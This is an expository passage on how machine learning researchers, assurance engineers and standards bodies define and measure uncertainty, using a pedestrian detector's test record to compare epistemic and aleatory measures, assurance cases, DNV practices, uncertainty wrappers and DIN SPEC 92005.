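One proposal defines uncertainty in terms of a decision and the loss that would follow from each action. Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action, according to the decision-maker's own beliefs. Two familiar measures, variance and entropy, are special cases. Uncertainty equals the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and it equals the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

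For example, suppose that a car's braking for nothing carries a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian carries a loss of 20. If the probability of a pedestrian is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for braking and 20*p* for not braking. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two. It peaks at about 0.95 when *p* is about 5%, where the two expected losses are equal. At 50%, where entropy is highest, the car should clearly brake, and the uncertainty is only 0.5.

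The reducible part changes as well. When two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy formula yields 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But the car should brake whichever network is right, so finding out which one is right would not lower the expected cost. If the second network gave 0.01 instead, the car should brake only if the first network were right, and finding out would cut the expected cost from 0.545 to 0.15.

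In general, let *h* be the uncertainty measure that follows from the decision. The expected reduction from *m* new observations is

expected reduction = *h*(now) − E[*h*(after *m* new observations)].

To calculate how much new data is expected to reduce uncertainty, a developer has to specify the loss, the learning method and how the data will be collected. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of uncertainty as the reduction expected from unlimited data, but they advise developers to focus more on the reduction expected from a realistic amount. They suggest that this estimate is more useful for choosing new data than dividing uncertainty into two parts that nobody can measure exactly.

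They also tested how well mutual information estimates the eventual fall in a prediction's uncertainty as data accumulates. They used very simple models guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data, gave them 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, and averaged the errors over 50 random runs. With few observations, the estimate could be poor. Mutual information was closer to the amount of information the next observation would provide about the model's parameters. This may explain why it works well for choosing training examples even though it is an unreliable measure of how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove.

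The proposal has practical difficulties, some of which Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The right loss can be hard to choose, and people may disagree about how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. A developer also doesn't know what new data will look like, so the expected reduction has to be estimated with a model that may be wrong.

### An ensemble that agrees

No amount of ordinary training data could reveal Young's hidden bit. The uncertainty about the bit is entirely epistemic according to the entropy formula but not according to the usual definition. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the formula and the definition in every case.

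Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only different data can remove. The division affects whether a manufacturer should spend money on more of the same data or on different data. If only one in 10,000 training images shows a street at night, for example, a developer who adds a few hundred images in the same proportions will learn almost nothing about streets at night.

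More of the usual data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's artificial problems, the training data contain no information about the hidden quantity, and raising the number of training examples from 2 to 32 increased epistemic uncertainty from about 0.017 to 0.021 bits. The increase was small, but it appeared in all ten runs.

Young's results on ensembles have more direct consequences for a detector. In one experiment, a hidden bit determined whether the probability of an outcome was 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who doesn't know the bit should have 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the same as when one network predicts 0.9 and another predicts 0.1. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and used the disagreement among the networks in each ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at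 the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits.

Training caused the collapse because a network that doesn't know the hidden bit gets the best average score by predicting 0.5, and all eight networks learned to do so. The formula then gave 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatory, just as it did for two networks that both treat an image as a coin toss. A developer would conclude there was nothing left to learn, although a single observation from the right region would reduce the epistemic uncertainty from 0.53 to 0.21 bits.

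The opposite error can occur when a model has more parameters than training examples. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 parameters, on 20 examples. Many parameter settings fit so few examples perfectly, and each model ended near its starting values. The disagreement between models therefore depended on how widely the developer had spread the random starting values. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance between the models' predictions, even though the data are the same.

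Young built these extreme cases to make the errors visible. The proof of the collapse applies to networks that train on many versions of a problem, and Young places ordinary ensembles somewhere between the two extremes. The results show that agreement in an ensemble is not enough to rule out epistemic uncertainty, but not how large the error would be for a typical pedestrian detector.

### Do the measures separate the two kinds?

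Experiments on ordinary image classifiers suggest that the epistemic and aleatory scores often carry nearly the same information. The ICLR blog post reports a benchmark in which Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both scores with twelve methods and compared how the scores ranked the images. For every method, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The two scores were also about as good as each other at spotting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human labellers would disagree.

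Paplhám and colleagues object that the true uncertainties may be correlated too. A pedestrian half hidden by rain is hard both for people to recognise and for a network to learn about, so a high correlation might be correct. Checking this requires the true uncertainty for each image, which ordinary datasets don't provide because each image has only one label.

One study used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. It measured epistemic uncertainty as the network's "regret", which is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Suppose 35 of 50 people say that an image shows a pedestrian. The best prediction is a probability of 0.7, and its expected loss, 0.88 bits, is the aleatory uncertainty. If the network gives a probability of 0.95, its expected loss is 1.35 bits, so its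 regret is 0.47 bits.

Paplhám and colleagues then ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores picked out the images with high regret. They compared this ranking with rankings from other common tests: spotting unfamiliar images, choosing new training examples, and picking out the images with the highest total expected loss. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty labels each; the DCIC collection, which includes images of plankton and trees; and APPA-REAL, in which people guessed the ages of faces.

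| Test compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting slightly unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Spotting very unfamiliar images | 0.04 | Not a separate test | 0.47 |
| Choosing new training examples | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Picking out the highest total loss | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A method that does best on one of the first three tests may therefore do badly at finding regret. Paplhám and colleagues show mathematically that each test has a different ideal score, so this isn't only a flaw in the methods. The ideal score for spotting unfamiliar images depends on how common an image is in each of two sets, not on whether the network classifies it correctly. The ideal score for choosing a training example depends on how much its label would improve predictions for all other images. Even the true regret worked poorly for choosing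 which images to label. When the DCIC networks learned from one label per image, choosing by regret gave a median result 4% worse than choosing at random.

The rankings for regret and for total loss are nearly the same because most of these datasets contain few images for which the two differ. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatory and epistemic parts have a correlation of 0.87, so much of the overlap that Mucsányi and colleagues found could be real. For the same reason, a method could do well on such data without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

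Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets, one of pigs and one of trees, where total loss and regret differed clearly and separate scores could have helped. On a scale from 0 (the best possible use of the scores) to 1 (random guessing), the typical method scored 0.40 and 0.28, respectively. Combining a method's aleatory and epistemic scores closed only 4% and 9% more of the gap than using the better score alone. The evidence from two datasets is limited, but it suggests that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly even where doing so would be useful.

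The human labels are also an imperfect standard for a safety assessment. If 35 of 50 people see a pedestrian in a picture, the 70% describes their opinions. Someone either was or was not standing in the road, and a second sensor might have shown which. A detector could match the labellers perfectly, with zero regret, and still miss people whom the labellers also missed.

### Unfamiliar images

Some researchers want to give unfamiliar inputs a category of their own. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) make this case in a position paper, *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*. They add "domain uncertainty", which concerns whether an input belongs to the kind of data the network trained on. A network normally describes only how probable each label is for a given image. They argue that developers should also model how probable the image itself is, and multiply the two:

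*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*).

Disagreement between networks may not measure epistemic uncertainty reliably, because the measure has an upper limit. In an ensemble of *M* equally weighted networks, the epistemic part of the entropy formula cannot exceed log₂ *M* bits, or 2.3 bits for five networks. Images that are unfamiliar to very different degrees may therefore get similar scores. If a detector only reports whether a pedestrian is present, the total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so the epistemic part cannot either. Disagreement also misses the uncertainty entirely when all the networks confidently make the same mistake.

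Aldomà and colleagues illustrated this with five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the source of the photographs in CIFAR-10H. A fifth of the test images came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The unfamiliar SVHN images tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and the SVHN images did not have consistently higher epistemic scores. An operator who rejected every image with a high score would also have rejected many valid images. The epistemic score rose with the aleatory score, as in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

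This result comes from one ensemble on one pair of datasets, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Paplhám and colleagues found that spotting unfamiliar images and finding regret are different tasks, which is consistent with separating domain uncertainty from the other two kinds. For the same reason, a high domain score is not a prediction of error. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be easy to detect despite looking unlike anything in the training data, while a person in dark clothing at dusk may be hard to detect despite looking familiar.

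Language models raise further problems for the two categories. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), who also wrote the ICLR blog post, argue in another position paper that the traditional division is too limited for agents that talk with users. Their blog post cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which belongs clearly to either category. They would keep the two terms but ask researchers who use them to state exactly what they mean.

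### The defence of the distinction

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) reply to the critics in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise it, they argue that the distinction only makes sense relative to a stated setup, which specifies what can change, such as the amount of data, the measurements available for each case or the type of model. The same uncertainty may be aleatory in one setup and epistemic in another, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued for engineering models. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas or in unstated assumptions, but not in the distinction itself.

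This answers several of the objections. The 0.53 bits of model bias in the blurred shapes can be irreducible for someone who must keep the simple model and reducible for someone who can replace it, without contradiction. Young's hidden bit is likewise reducible if the setup allows data from the other region. Young anticipated this defence and replied that it gives up the usual definition, which refers to training data without qualification. Young also doubts that practitioners use the more careful definition. Software that automatically requests more ordinary training data whenever an epistemic score is high relies on the unqualified definition, even if its developers would state a different one.

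The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that uncertainty can be called reducible only after specifying what may change. They differ on whether to keep using the words "epistemic" and "aleatory" for the results. An assessor can use a statement such as "testing 1,000 more pedestrians at night would cut the standard error to less than 60 misses" with or without the label "epistemic". The defence of the two terms is weaker on measurement, because a coherent definition of epistemic uncertainty does not ensure that ensemble disagreement is a good estimate of it.

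Alamri and colleagues take a middle position. They keep both terms, tie them to specific resources such as data or computing power, and add a third term for the distance between predictions and reality, which they call grounding. With the loss that leads to entropy, their formula is

overall score = grounding + disagreement + average entropy.

The last two terms are the epistemic and aleatory parts of the usual formula. Suppose that half of the images of a dark underpass show a pedestrian, but every network in an ensemble puts the probability of a pedestrian at 1%. The disagreement is 0 and the average entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the usual formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind, while the grounding term is 0.92 bits.

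Alamri and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on 200 artificial examples. A very small network and a much larger one were equally far from the truth, but the small one was more uncertain than the data justified and the large one less. Someone who compared only their uncertainty would have trusted the larger network more, even though it was no more accurate.

No developer can calculate the grounding term from a network alone, because the calculation requires the true probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to show whether a model deserves trust, and that the model must be evaluated against an outside source. The pedestrian detector's record of 12 misses in 1,000 is evidence of this kind.

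### From one image to ten thousand

Even a perfect uncertainty score for each image would not be enough for a risk assessment. As with variance, the epistemic share is tiny for the next pedestrian but large for the next 10,000. For the next pedestrian, the entropy formula gives an epistemic share of 0.0007 bits out of about 0.1. An assessor who looked only at single predictions would see almost no reason to test further.

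The epistemic share also depends on the measure. For the 10,000 pedestrians, the epistemic part, which comes from uncertainty about the miss rate, is 91% of the variance but only 24% of the entropy (about 1.7 of 7.2 bits). The shares differ because variance depends on the square of the spread and entropy on its logarithm. Anyone who reports an epistemic share therefore has to name the measure as well as the quantity.

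An assessor also cannot find the uncertainty about a total by adding up the scores for single images. Suppose two networks disagree about whether each of 100 images contains a pedestrian, one giving a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and that one of the two is right throughout. Every image has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the same network always gives the higher probability, the images contain either about 90 pedestrians or about 10. If each network gives the higher probability for half of the images, both predict about 50 pedestrians. The image scores are the same in both cases, but the uncertainty about the total is much greater in the first. Aldomà and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Osband and colleagues for networks that predict outcomes for several inputs jointly, which would capture this difference.

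The measures also depend on the assumption that the right answer lies within the chosen class of models. If a developer trains every network in an ensemble on daytime images from one camera, the networks may all miss the pedestrian in some night images and still agree with one another. Methods such as uncertainty wrappers estimate a model's error rate from separate test data instead of from the networks' agreement, but the test data must match the conditions of use.

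## What does uncertainty mean in the assurance of machine learning?

Assurance engineers try to establish whether a test record supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as having good reasons to be confident that a claim is true or will come true. Such a claim usually concerns a whole system over a period of use, whereas machine learning researchers mostly compute uncertainty for single outputs.

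Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector claims that its long-run miss rate on the streets is at most 2%. After 12 misses in the test of 1,000, the assessor can be about 96% sure that the rate is at most 2% under test conditions, but the streets may differ from the test. If the assessor is 80% sure that the streets resemble the test, and knows nothing about the miss rate if they don't, the probability that the claim is true is between 77% (0.8 × 96%) and 97%. A test ten times as large, with the same share of misses, would make the assessor almost certain that the rate under test conditions is at most 2%, but the probability that the claim is true could still be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

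Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the argument and evidence for a claim hold. An example is doubt about whether the streets where a system will operate resemble those in its test. This uncertainty is epistemic, but a score for a single image would not reveal it.

### Assurance cases

Engineers set out the grounds for a claim in an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 describes an assurance case as a reasoned document that auditors can check. It contains the claim, a systematic argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions. According to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025), interest in such cases grew considerably after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

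*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a top-level claim for any AI system: within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Because this covers only the defined scope, a car's detector for daytime use can satisfy the claim even if it performs badly at night, provided that something keeps the car from driving after dark.

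Many assurance cases follow a layout that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in 1958. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025) explains the layout's six parts, which the detector can illustrate.

| Part of the argument | Example for the detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The long-run miss rate in use is at most 2% |
| Data | The detector missed 12 of 1,000 pedestrians in testing |
| Warrant, which links the data to the claim | The streets in use resemble the test |
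| Backing, which supports the warrant | A record of how the testers chose their streets |
| Qualifier, which states how strong the link is | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal, which states when the warrant fails | The car drives mostly at night |

The 96% applies only to the step from the test result to the rate under test conditions. An assessor can also doubt the warrant, its backing, or whether 2% is a sensible limit. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a claim may itself state a degree of uncertainty, such as a less than 5% chance that the detector will miss more than 200 of the next 10,000 pedestrians. The assessor can doubt that claim too.

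AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. In its six stages, developers define the component's role in the wider system, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they collect evidence and fit it into a template argument. For the detector, they would turn "do not hit pedestrians" into a limit on the miss rate at the requirements stage, and use the 12 misses in 1,000 as evidence at the verification stage. Burton and Herd (2023) note in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that the AMLAS guidance stresses that developers will have to repeat stages, and that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its conditions of use.

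### From complexity to assurance uncertainty

Burton and Herd ask why it is so hard to argue convincingly that a machine learning system is safe. They define uncertainty broadly as anything short of complete, deterministic knowledge of a system. Like the definition in ISO 31073, this treats even randomness as missing knowledge. They then distinguish uncertainty by where it arises: in the environment, such as city traffic, which is too complex to model completely; in the sensors, which observe the environment imperfectly; and in the system that interprets those observations, which contains models that may be wrong.

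Complexity also makes it hard to specify what a system should do. No developer can describe what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so the training images serve as part of the specification. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The gap grows as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and as people hand over to the system decisions that they used to make with an understanding of the context.

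Burton and Herd match their terms to ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a software bug or a broken chip. ISO 21448 deals with harm that vehicles cause without such a fault, because of their limitations or foreseeable misuse. An example of a specification insufficiency would be a requirement that leaves open whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. A performance insufficiency would be a detector's tendency to miss people when low sun shines into the camera. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the weakness. Under ISO 21448, developers try to find as many triggering conditions as possible, to make the vehicle safe in them and leave fewer unknown.

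An assessor who doesn't know all the triggering conditions can't tell whether the test included them, which is how these insufficiencies lead to assurance uncertainty. Burton and Herd express the problem formally. Let *A* be the assumptions about the conditions of use, *G* the guarantee that the system should provide, and AC the acceptance criterion, here written as a minimum success rate. The system is acceptably safe if

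P(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ AC,

where the probability depends on how often each input occurs in use. Since nobody knows those frequencies exactly, developers estimate a failure rate λ from a sample, usually giving every test case equal weight, and check whether 1 − λ ≥ AC. For the detector, 1 − 1.2% is 98.8%, which meets a criterion of 98%. If the day and night miss rates are 0.5% and 4%, however, the true rate rises above 2% once more than 43% of encounters take place at night. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

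### Levels of doubt

To compare such doubts, Burton and Herd borrow a scale from the economist Sheila Dow.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes that are inherently random | Which pedestrians it will miss, if the miss rate is known |
| 2 | How far to believe a statement, given the evidence | How close the true miss rate under test conditions is to 1.2% |
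| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test included enough night scenes |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Whether some unknown condition causes misses |

Level 1 corresponds to aleatory uncertainty, while the other levels divide epistemic uncertainty according to what the assessor doesn't know. At each level, the assessor may be certain, mildly uncertain, severely uncertain or ignorant. An assurance argument warrants high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so a narrow confidence interval can't make up for a poor understanding of what causes misses.

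At level 2, Burton and Herd use an unusual measure of uncertainty, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the degree of belief in a statement. An assessor who gives a claim a probability of 1% would then have an uncertainty of 99%, even though they are nearly sure that the claim is false. With the entropy formula, their uncertainty would be close to zero. In assurance, where the aim is to support a claim, 1 − *p* makes more sense as a measure of lack of support for the claim than of lack of knowledge.

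Burton and Herd apply their scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The most serious uncertainty they identify is an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. Developers can describe the possible inputs only in words, so they may not know about relevant features of people or their surroundings, which puts the uncertainty at level 4. To address it, developers can change the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. They can also restrict where the system operates, or keep collecting observations after release.

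A second example is software that warns when an image looks unlike the training data. Its developers have to define "unlike", which is difficult if they can't describe the normal inputs well. Unusual images are rare, so there is little evidence of how well the warnings work. It may also be unclear how much unusual images contribute to the failure rate. Burton and Herd suggest tests with artificial images and experiments to find out which unusual inputs cause errors. Without such experiments, an assessor could have a precise detection rate for the warning software and still not know whether it prevents any misses.

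Developers can't resolve all of this uncertainty before release, so Burton and Herd recommend starting with tight restrictions and loosening them as evidence accumulates. The detector might first be used in a shuttle bus on a fixed daytime route, and only later in a car that can drive anywhere. They acknowledge that observations from use can also increase uncertainty, for example by revealing a previously unknown triggering condition. The operator may then have to restrict the system again or withdraw it.

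They concluded in 2023 that a convincing argument may be possible when either the task or the system's behaviour is well understood. When both are highly uncertain, they considered a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods then available. They based this judgement on analysis and did not test whether different assessors would place a given doubt at the same level. They point out that methods for calculating a single confidence score for a whole argument have a similar weakness, because someone has to supply the confidence values for its parts.

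### Does more knowledge reduce risk?

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, connects assurance to risk more directly. Haugen, who works there, adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk and divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory. In this account, changing the system's design or operating conditions can reduce the consequences or the aleatory uncertainty, while assurance strengthens knowledge, which reduces epistemic uncertainty "and, thereby, the risk".

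More test data can reduce epistemic uncertainty about a system and still raise its assessed risk. After the first test, the detector had about a 4% chance of missing more than 200 of the next 10,000 pedestrians. Suppose the manufacturer tests it on another 1,000 under the same conditions, and it misses 20. The standard deviation due to the unknown miss rate falls from about 36 misses to about 28, but the expected number of misses rises from 130 to 165, and the chance of more than 200 rises to about 13%.

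New evidence doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. If a detector missed nobody in its first 1,000 encounters with people and missed 10 in the next 1,000, the standard deviation for its miss rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points, because the second result would conflict with the low miss rate suggested by the first.

On average, a test leaves the assessed probability of harm where it was. If *B* is the event of exceeding the limit, then

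E[P(*B* | test result)] = P(*B*).

Before the second test, the assessor knows that some results would raise the 4% figure and others would lower it. The possible new figures, weighted by their probabilities, average 4%, because otherwise the assessor would already have reason to state a different one. The test lowers the risk only if people act on the result, for instance by holding back the detector after 20 misses and releasing it after 10.

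Haugen's separate concept of "assurance risk" fits this better. It is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one because of weak or inaccurate knowledge. A second test can be expected to reduce this risk, even if its result raises the assessed risk of the system. Haugen also writes that knowledge may "decrease or establish" the uncertainty about a claim, which allows for unfavorable results.

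McGeorge and Glomsrud, also at DNV, describe a system through "assurance contracts", each of which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. They make the related claim that the risk would be zero if anyone could be certain that the specifications were satisfied. Whether that is true depends on what is guaranteed. Certainty that the detector will never miss a pedestrian would leave no risk of a miss, but certainty that its miss rate is at most 2% would still allow an average of up to 200 misses in 10,000 encounters. An assessor who asks only whether the contract holds could overlook the aleatory uncertainty that such a guarantee allows.

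Contracts also make it practical to divide an assurance case among companies. McGeorge and Glomsrud first tried to build a single assurance case for an autonomous ferry, but the argument had too many parts and dependencies, and some of the companies involved did not want to share all their details. With contracts, the detector's supplier could guarantee a miss rate in daylight, and the car's manufacturer would be responsible for keeping the car off the road at night. An assessor then asks how the guarantee could fail even if its assumptions hold, and how the assumptions could fail even if another component meets its own contract.

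### Strength of knowledge in an assurance case

Haugen also wants assessors to judge how strong their knowledge is, and recommends examining how objective the inquiry was, including how people produced the evidence, how they reasoned about it, and whether experts with different backgrounds agree. For the detector, an assessor might ask whether the testers chose the streets before seeing any results, and whether they worked independently of the developers. Haugen rejects part of Flage and Aven's approach, which counts knowledge as strong only if, among other things, the assumptions seem very reasonable. Haugen objects that what seems "very reasonable" depends on a person's prior beliefs, and also warns against forcing assessors to use predefined levels.

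These questions are easier to check than whether something feels reasonable. But Haugen doesn't offer a formula for combining the answers and still relies on expert judgement, so two assessors could disagree about the detector just as they could under Flage and Aven's criteria. Haugen adds that compliance with an industry standard, which is often accepted without further justification, may not be enough for AI. A standard for a new technology may have little established practice behind it.

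People can also feel confident without good grounds. Haugen describes confidence both as a statistical measure and as a feeling that grows when information is coherent and easy to process. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated documents may seem coherent without supporting human understanding. They propose that each decision-maker write a small assurance case arguing that their own understanding is sufficient and stating what they do not understand. They applied this to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They also designed tests of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

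Barrett and colleagues also ask assessors to identify simplifications and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. Assuming a single miss rate for the detector is true enough for a car with the same mix of day and night driving as the test, but not for one that drives only at night.

### DNV's recommended practices

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), DNV-RP-0671, turns the company's approach into industry guidance for systems that contain AI components. It aims to strengthen knowledge about a system's properties and behaviour, and so increase confidence that the system meets expectations. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation on this practice, takes the definition of assurance from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 and the definition of risk from ISO 31000. The practice therefore combines a concept of assurance centred on claims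 with a concept of risk centred on objectives. Hafver links the two by describing assurance as identifying stakeholders' objectives and gathering knowledge to reduce uncertainty.

According to Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, engineers should decide what needs assurance by considering uncertainty, gaps in knowledge and the possible effects on stakeholders. The practice gives guidance on building a probabilistic model of how uncertainty about components affects claims about the system. It also discusses the strength of knowledge, so a calculated probability is not meant to justify confidence by itself.

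A companion document, DNV-RP-0665, applies to machine learning applications. DNV describes it as a set of assurance activities and requirements that keep them in line with their intended purpose and within acceptable risk. Someone assuring the detector's software could start from it, while the maker of the whole car would also need to consider the driver, the brakes and the streets.

In a position paper presented in March 2026, DNV says that AI is not a fixed, predictable component. Developers update models, data shift and operating conditions vary, so DNV considers a single assessment before release insufficient. It recommends real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated risk assessments.

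Another position paper, DNV's *Building Confidence in Model-Based Predictions*, distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. It separates randomness from knowledge gaps because this helps people make decisions, and it recommends designing experiments to reduce uncertainty.

### Uncertainty wrappers

In 2018, Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, classified uncertainty by its source instead of dividing it into epistemic and aleatory parts. Uncertainty about model fit arises because a trained model only approximates the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Uncertainty about data quality arises from inputs, such as dark or blurred images, that make errors more likely. Uncertainty about scope compliance arises because people may use the model outside the conditions it was built and tested for. The institute has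 also developed a way to estimate uncertainty while a system is running.

Developers can use the classification to decide where to look for each problem. They can measure model fit with ordinary test data, record data quality with sensors, and check scope against a description of the intended use. None of these sources of uncertainty is purely epistemic or aleatory. For instance, darkness makes some misses unpredictable, but the developers may also be unsure how much it raises the miss rate.

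An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a trained model and adds an uncertainty estimate to each output. To build one, developers label test cases with conditions such as light level and rain, and a decision tree divides the cases into groups with different error rates. The developers then calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. When the system is running, the wrapper identifies the current conditions and reports the bound for the matching group.

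A standard exact method for counts gives the following bounds from the detector's test record. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which 10 of the night encounters happened in heavy rain and the detector missed none of those pedestrians.

| Conditions | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Day | 4 of 800 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
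| Night | 8 of 200 | 4% | 7.1% |
| Night, heavy rain | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |

A car could slow down when the bound is 7.1% and continue at normal speed when it is 1.1%. In heavy rain the detector made no errors, but the bound rises to 26% because the developers have so little evidence for those conditions. The bound therefore combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The miss rate within each group describes random variation, and the margin above the observed rate allows for limited knowledge of that miss rate.

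The wrapper also has to allow for use outside the intended scope. Let *u* be the bound for the current conditions and *c* the probability that those conditions are within scope. A cautious developer can assume that the detector always fails outside its scope, which gives

overall bound = 1 − *c*(1 − *u*).

If *c* is 98% at night, the bound rises from 7.1% to about 9.0%. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *c*, which may be hard to check because developers have few test cases from outside the intended scope.

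A 95% upper confidence bound comes from a method that gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. If a developer divides the data into 20 groups and calculates a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 64%. Using more groups makes the estimates more specific to the situation but leaves less data for each one.

A bound on the miss rate is also different from the probability that a particular output is wrong. The miss rate applies only when a pedestrian is present, and that is what the car has to determine. If one night image in 100 contains a pedestrian, a miss rate of 7.1% means that a report of an empty road is wrong only about 0.07% of the time. Outside a busy station, where more images contain pedestrians, the same miss rate would make such reports wrong much more often.

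A wrapper also can't distinguish between two images in the same group. If the developers never recorded low sun as a condition, the wrapper will give the same bound whether or not the sun is blinding the camera. That is a level 4 doubt on Dow's scale, and the calculated confidence doesn't include it.

### Specifications for measuring uncertainty

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called DIN SPEC 92005, is a German specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the specification provides shared terminology, a classification of sources of uncertainty that draws on Kläs and Vollmer's, an overview of methods, and requirements. One of its worked examples uses an uncertainty wrapper and a decision tree for traffic sign recognition, and another concerns a drone that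 combines data from several sensors as it lands.

DIN SPEC 92005 begins its main discussion with a clause on how existing AI standards use the word "uncertainty". It explains aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in an annex marked "informative", which sets no requirements. The clauses on requirements and recommendations instead cover topics such as the sources of uncertainty, statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. This suits developers who want to report a dependable error rate without first deciding whether each part of it is random.

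ISO/IEC is preparing an international specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. Its planned scope covers terminology, methods and all stages of an AI system's life cycle. The proposal, which IEC circulated for comment, has nearly the same outline as DIN SPEC 92005. It argues that existing standards, including the AI risk management guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, don't consider uncertainty quantification in detail.

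The responsible committee registered the project on 6 August 2024 and assigned it to a joint working group on functional safety and AI. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as newly registered (stage 20.00), a stage that comes before a committee draft.

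## Where do assurance and risk management standards differ, and does it change a decision?

A company that wants to release the pedestrian detector may have to follow a risk management standard, a product safety standard and an assurance process, while its developers compute uncertainty scores for single images. The people doing this work all talk about uncertainty or probability, but they are unsure of different things, and these differences can decide whether the detector passes.

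### Four conceptions compared

| | ISO 31073 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Machine learning measures | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Whether an organisation will meet an objective | Whether harm will occur | An output, such as whether one image shows a pedestrian | Whether a claim about the system is true |
| Who is uncertain | The organisation | The guide doesn't specify | No person; the score comes from trained networks | The assessor, and anyone who relies on the claim |
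| Is randomness included? | Yes, if missing information includes future outcomes | Yes, within the probability | Yes, as a separate aleatory score | Yes, if the claim concerns outcomes, such as a number of misses |
| How people express it | Likelihood, in words or numbers | Probability, combined with severity | Entropy or variance for each output | An argument with evidence, sometimes with a probability |
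| What reduces it | Relevant information | The guide doesn't define uncertainty; protective measures reduce the risk | More training data or a better model, for the epistemic part | Better evidence, or a more modest claim |

In assurance, an engineer can reduce doubt by making a weaker claim, without changing the system. After the test in which the detector missed 12 of 1,000 pedestrians, the assessor can be about 74% sure that its long-run miss rate under test conditions is at most 1.5%, and about 96% sure that it is at most 2%.

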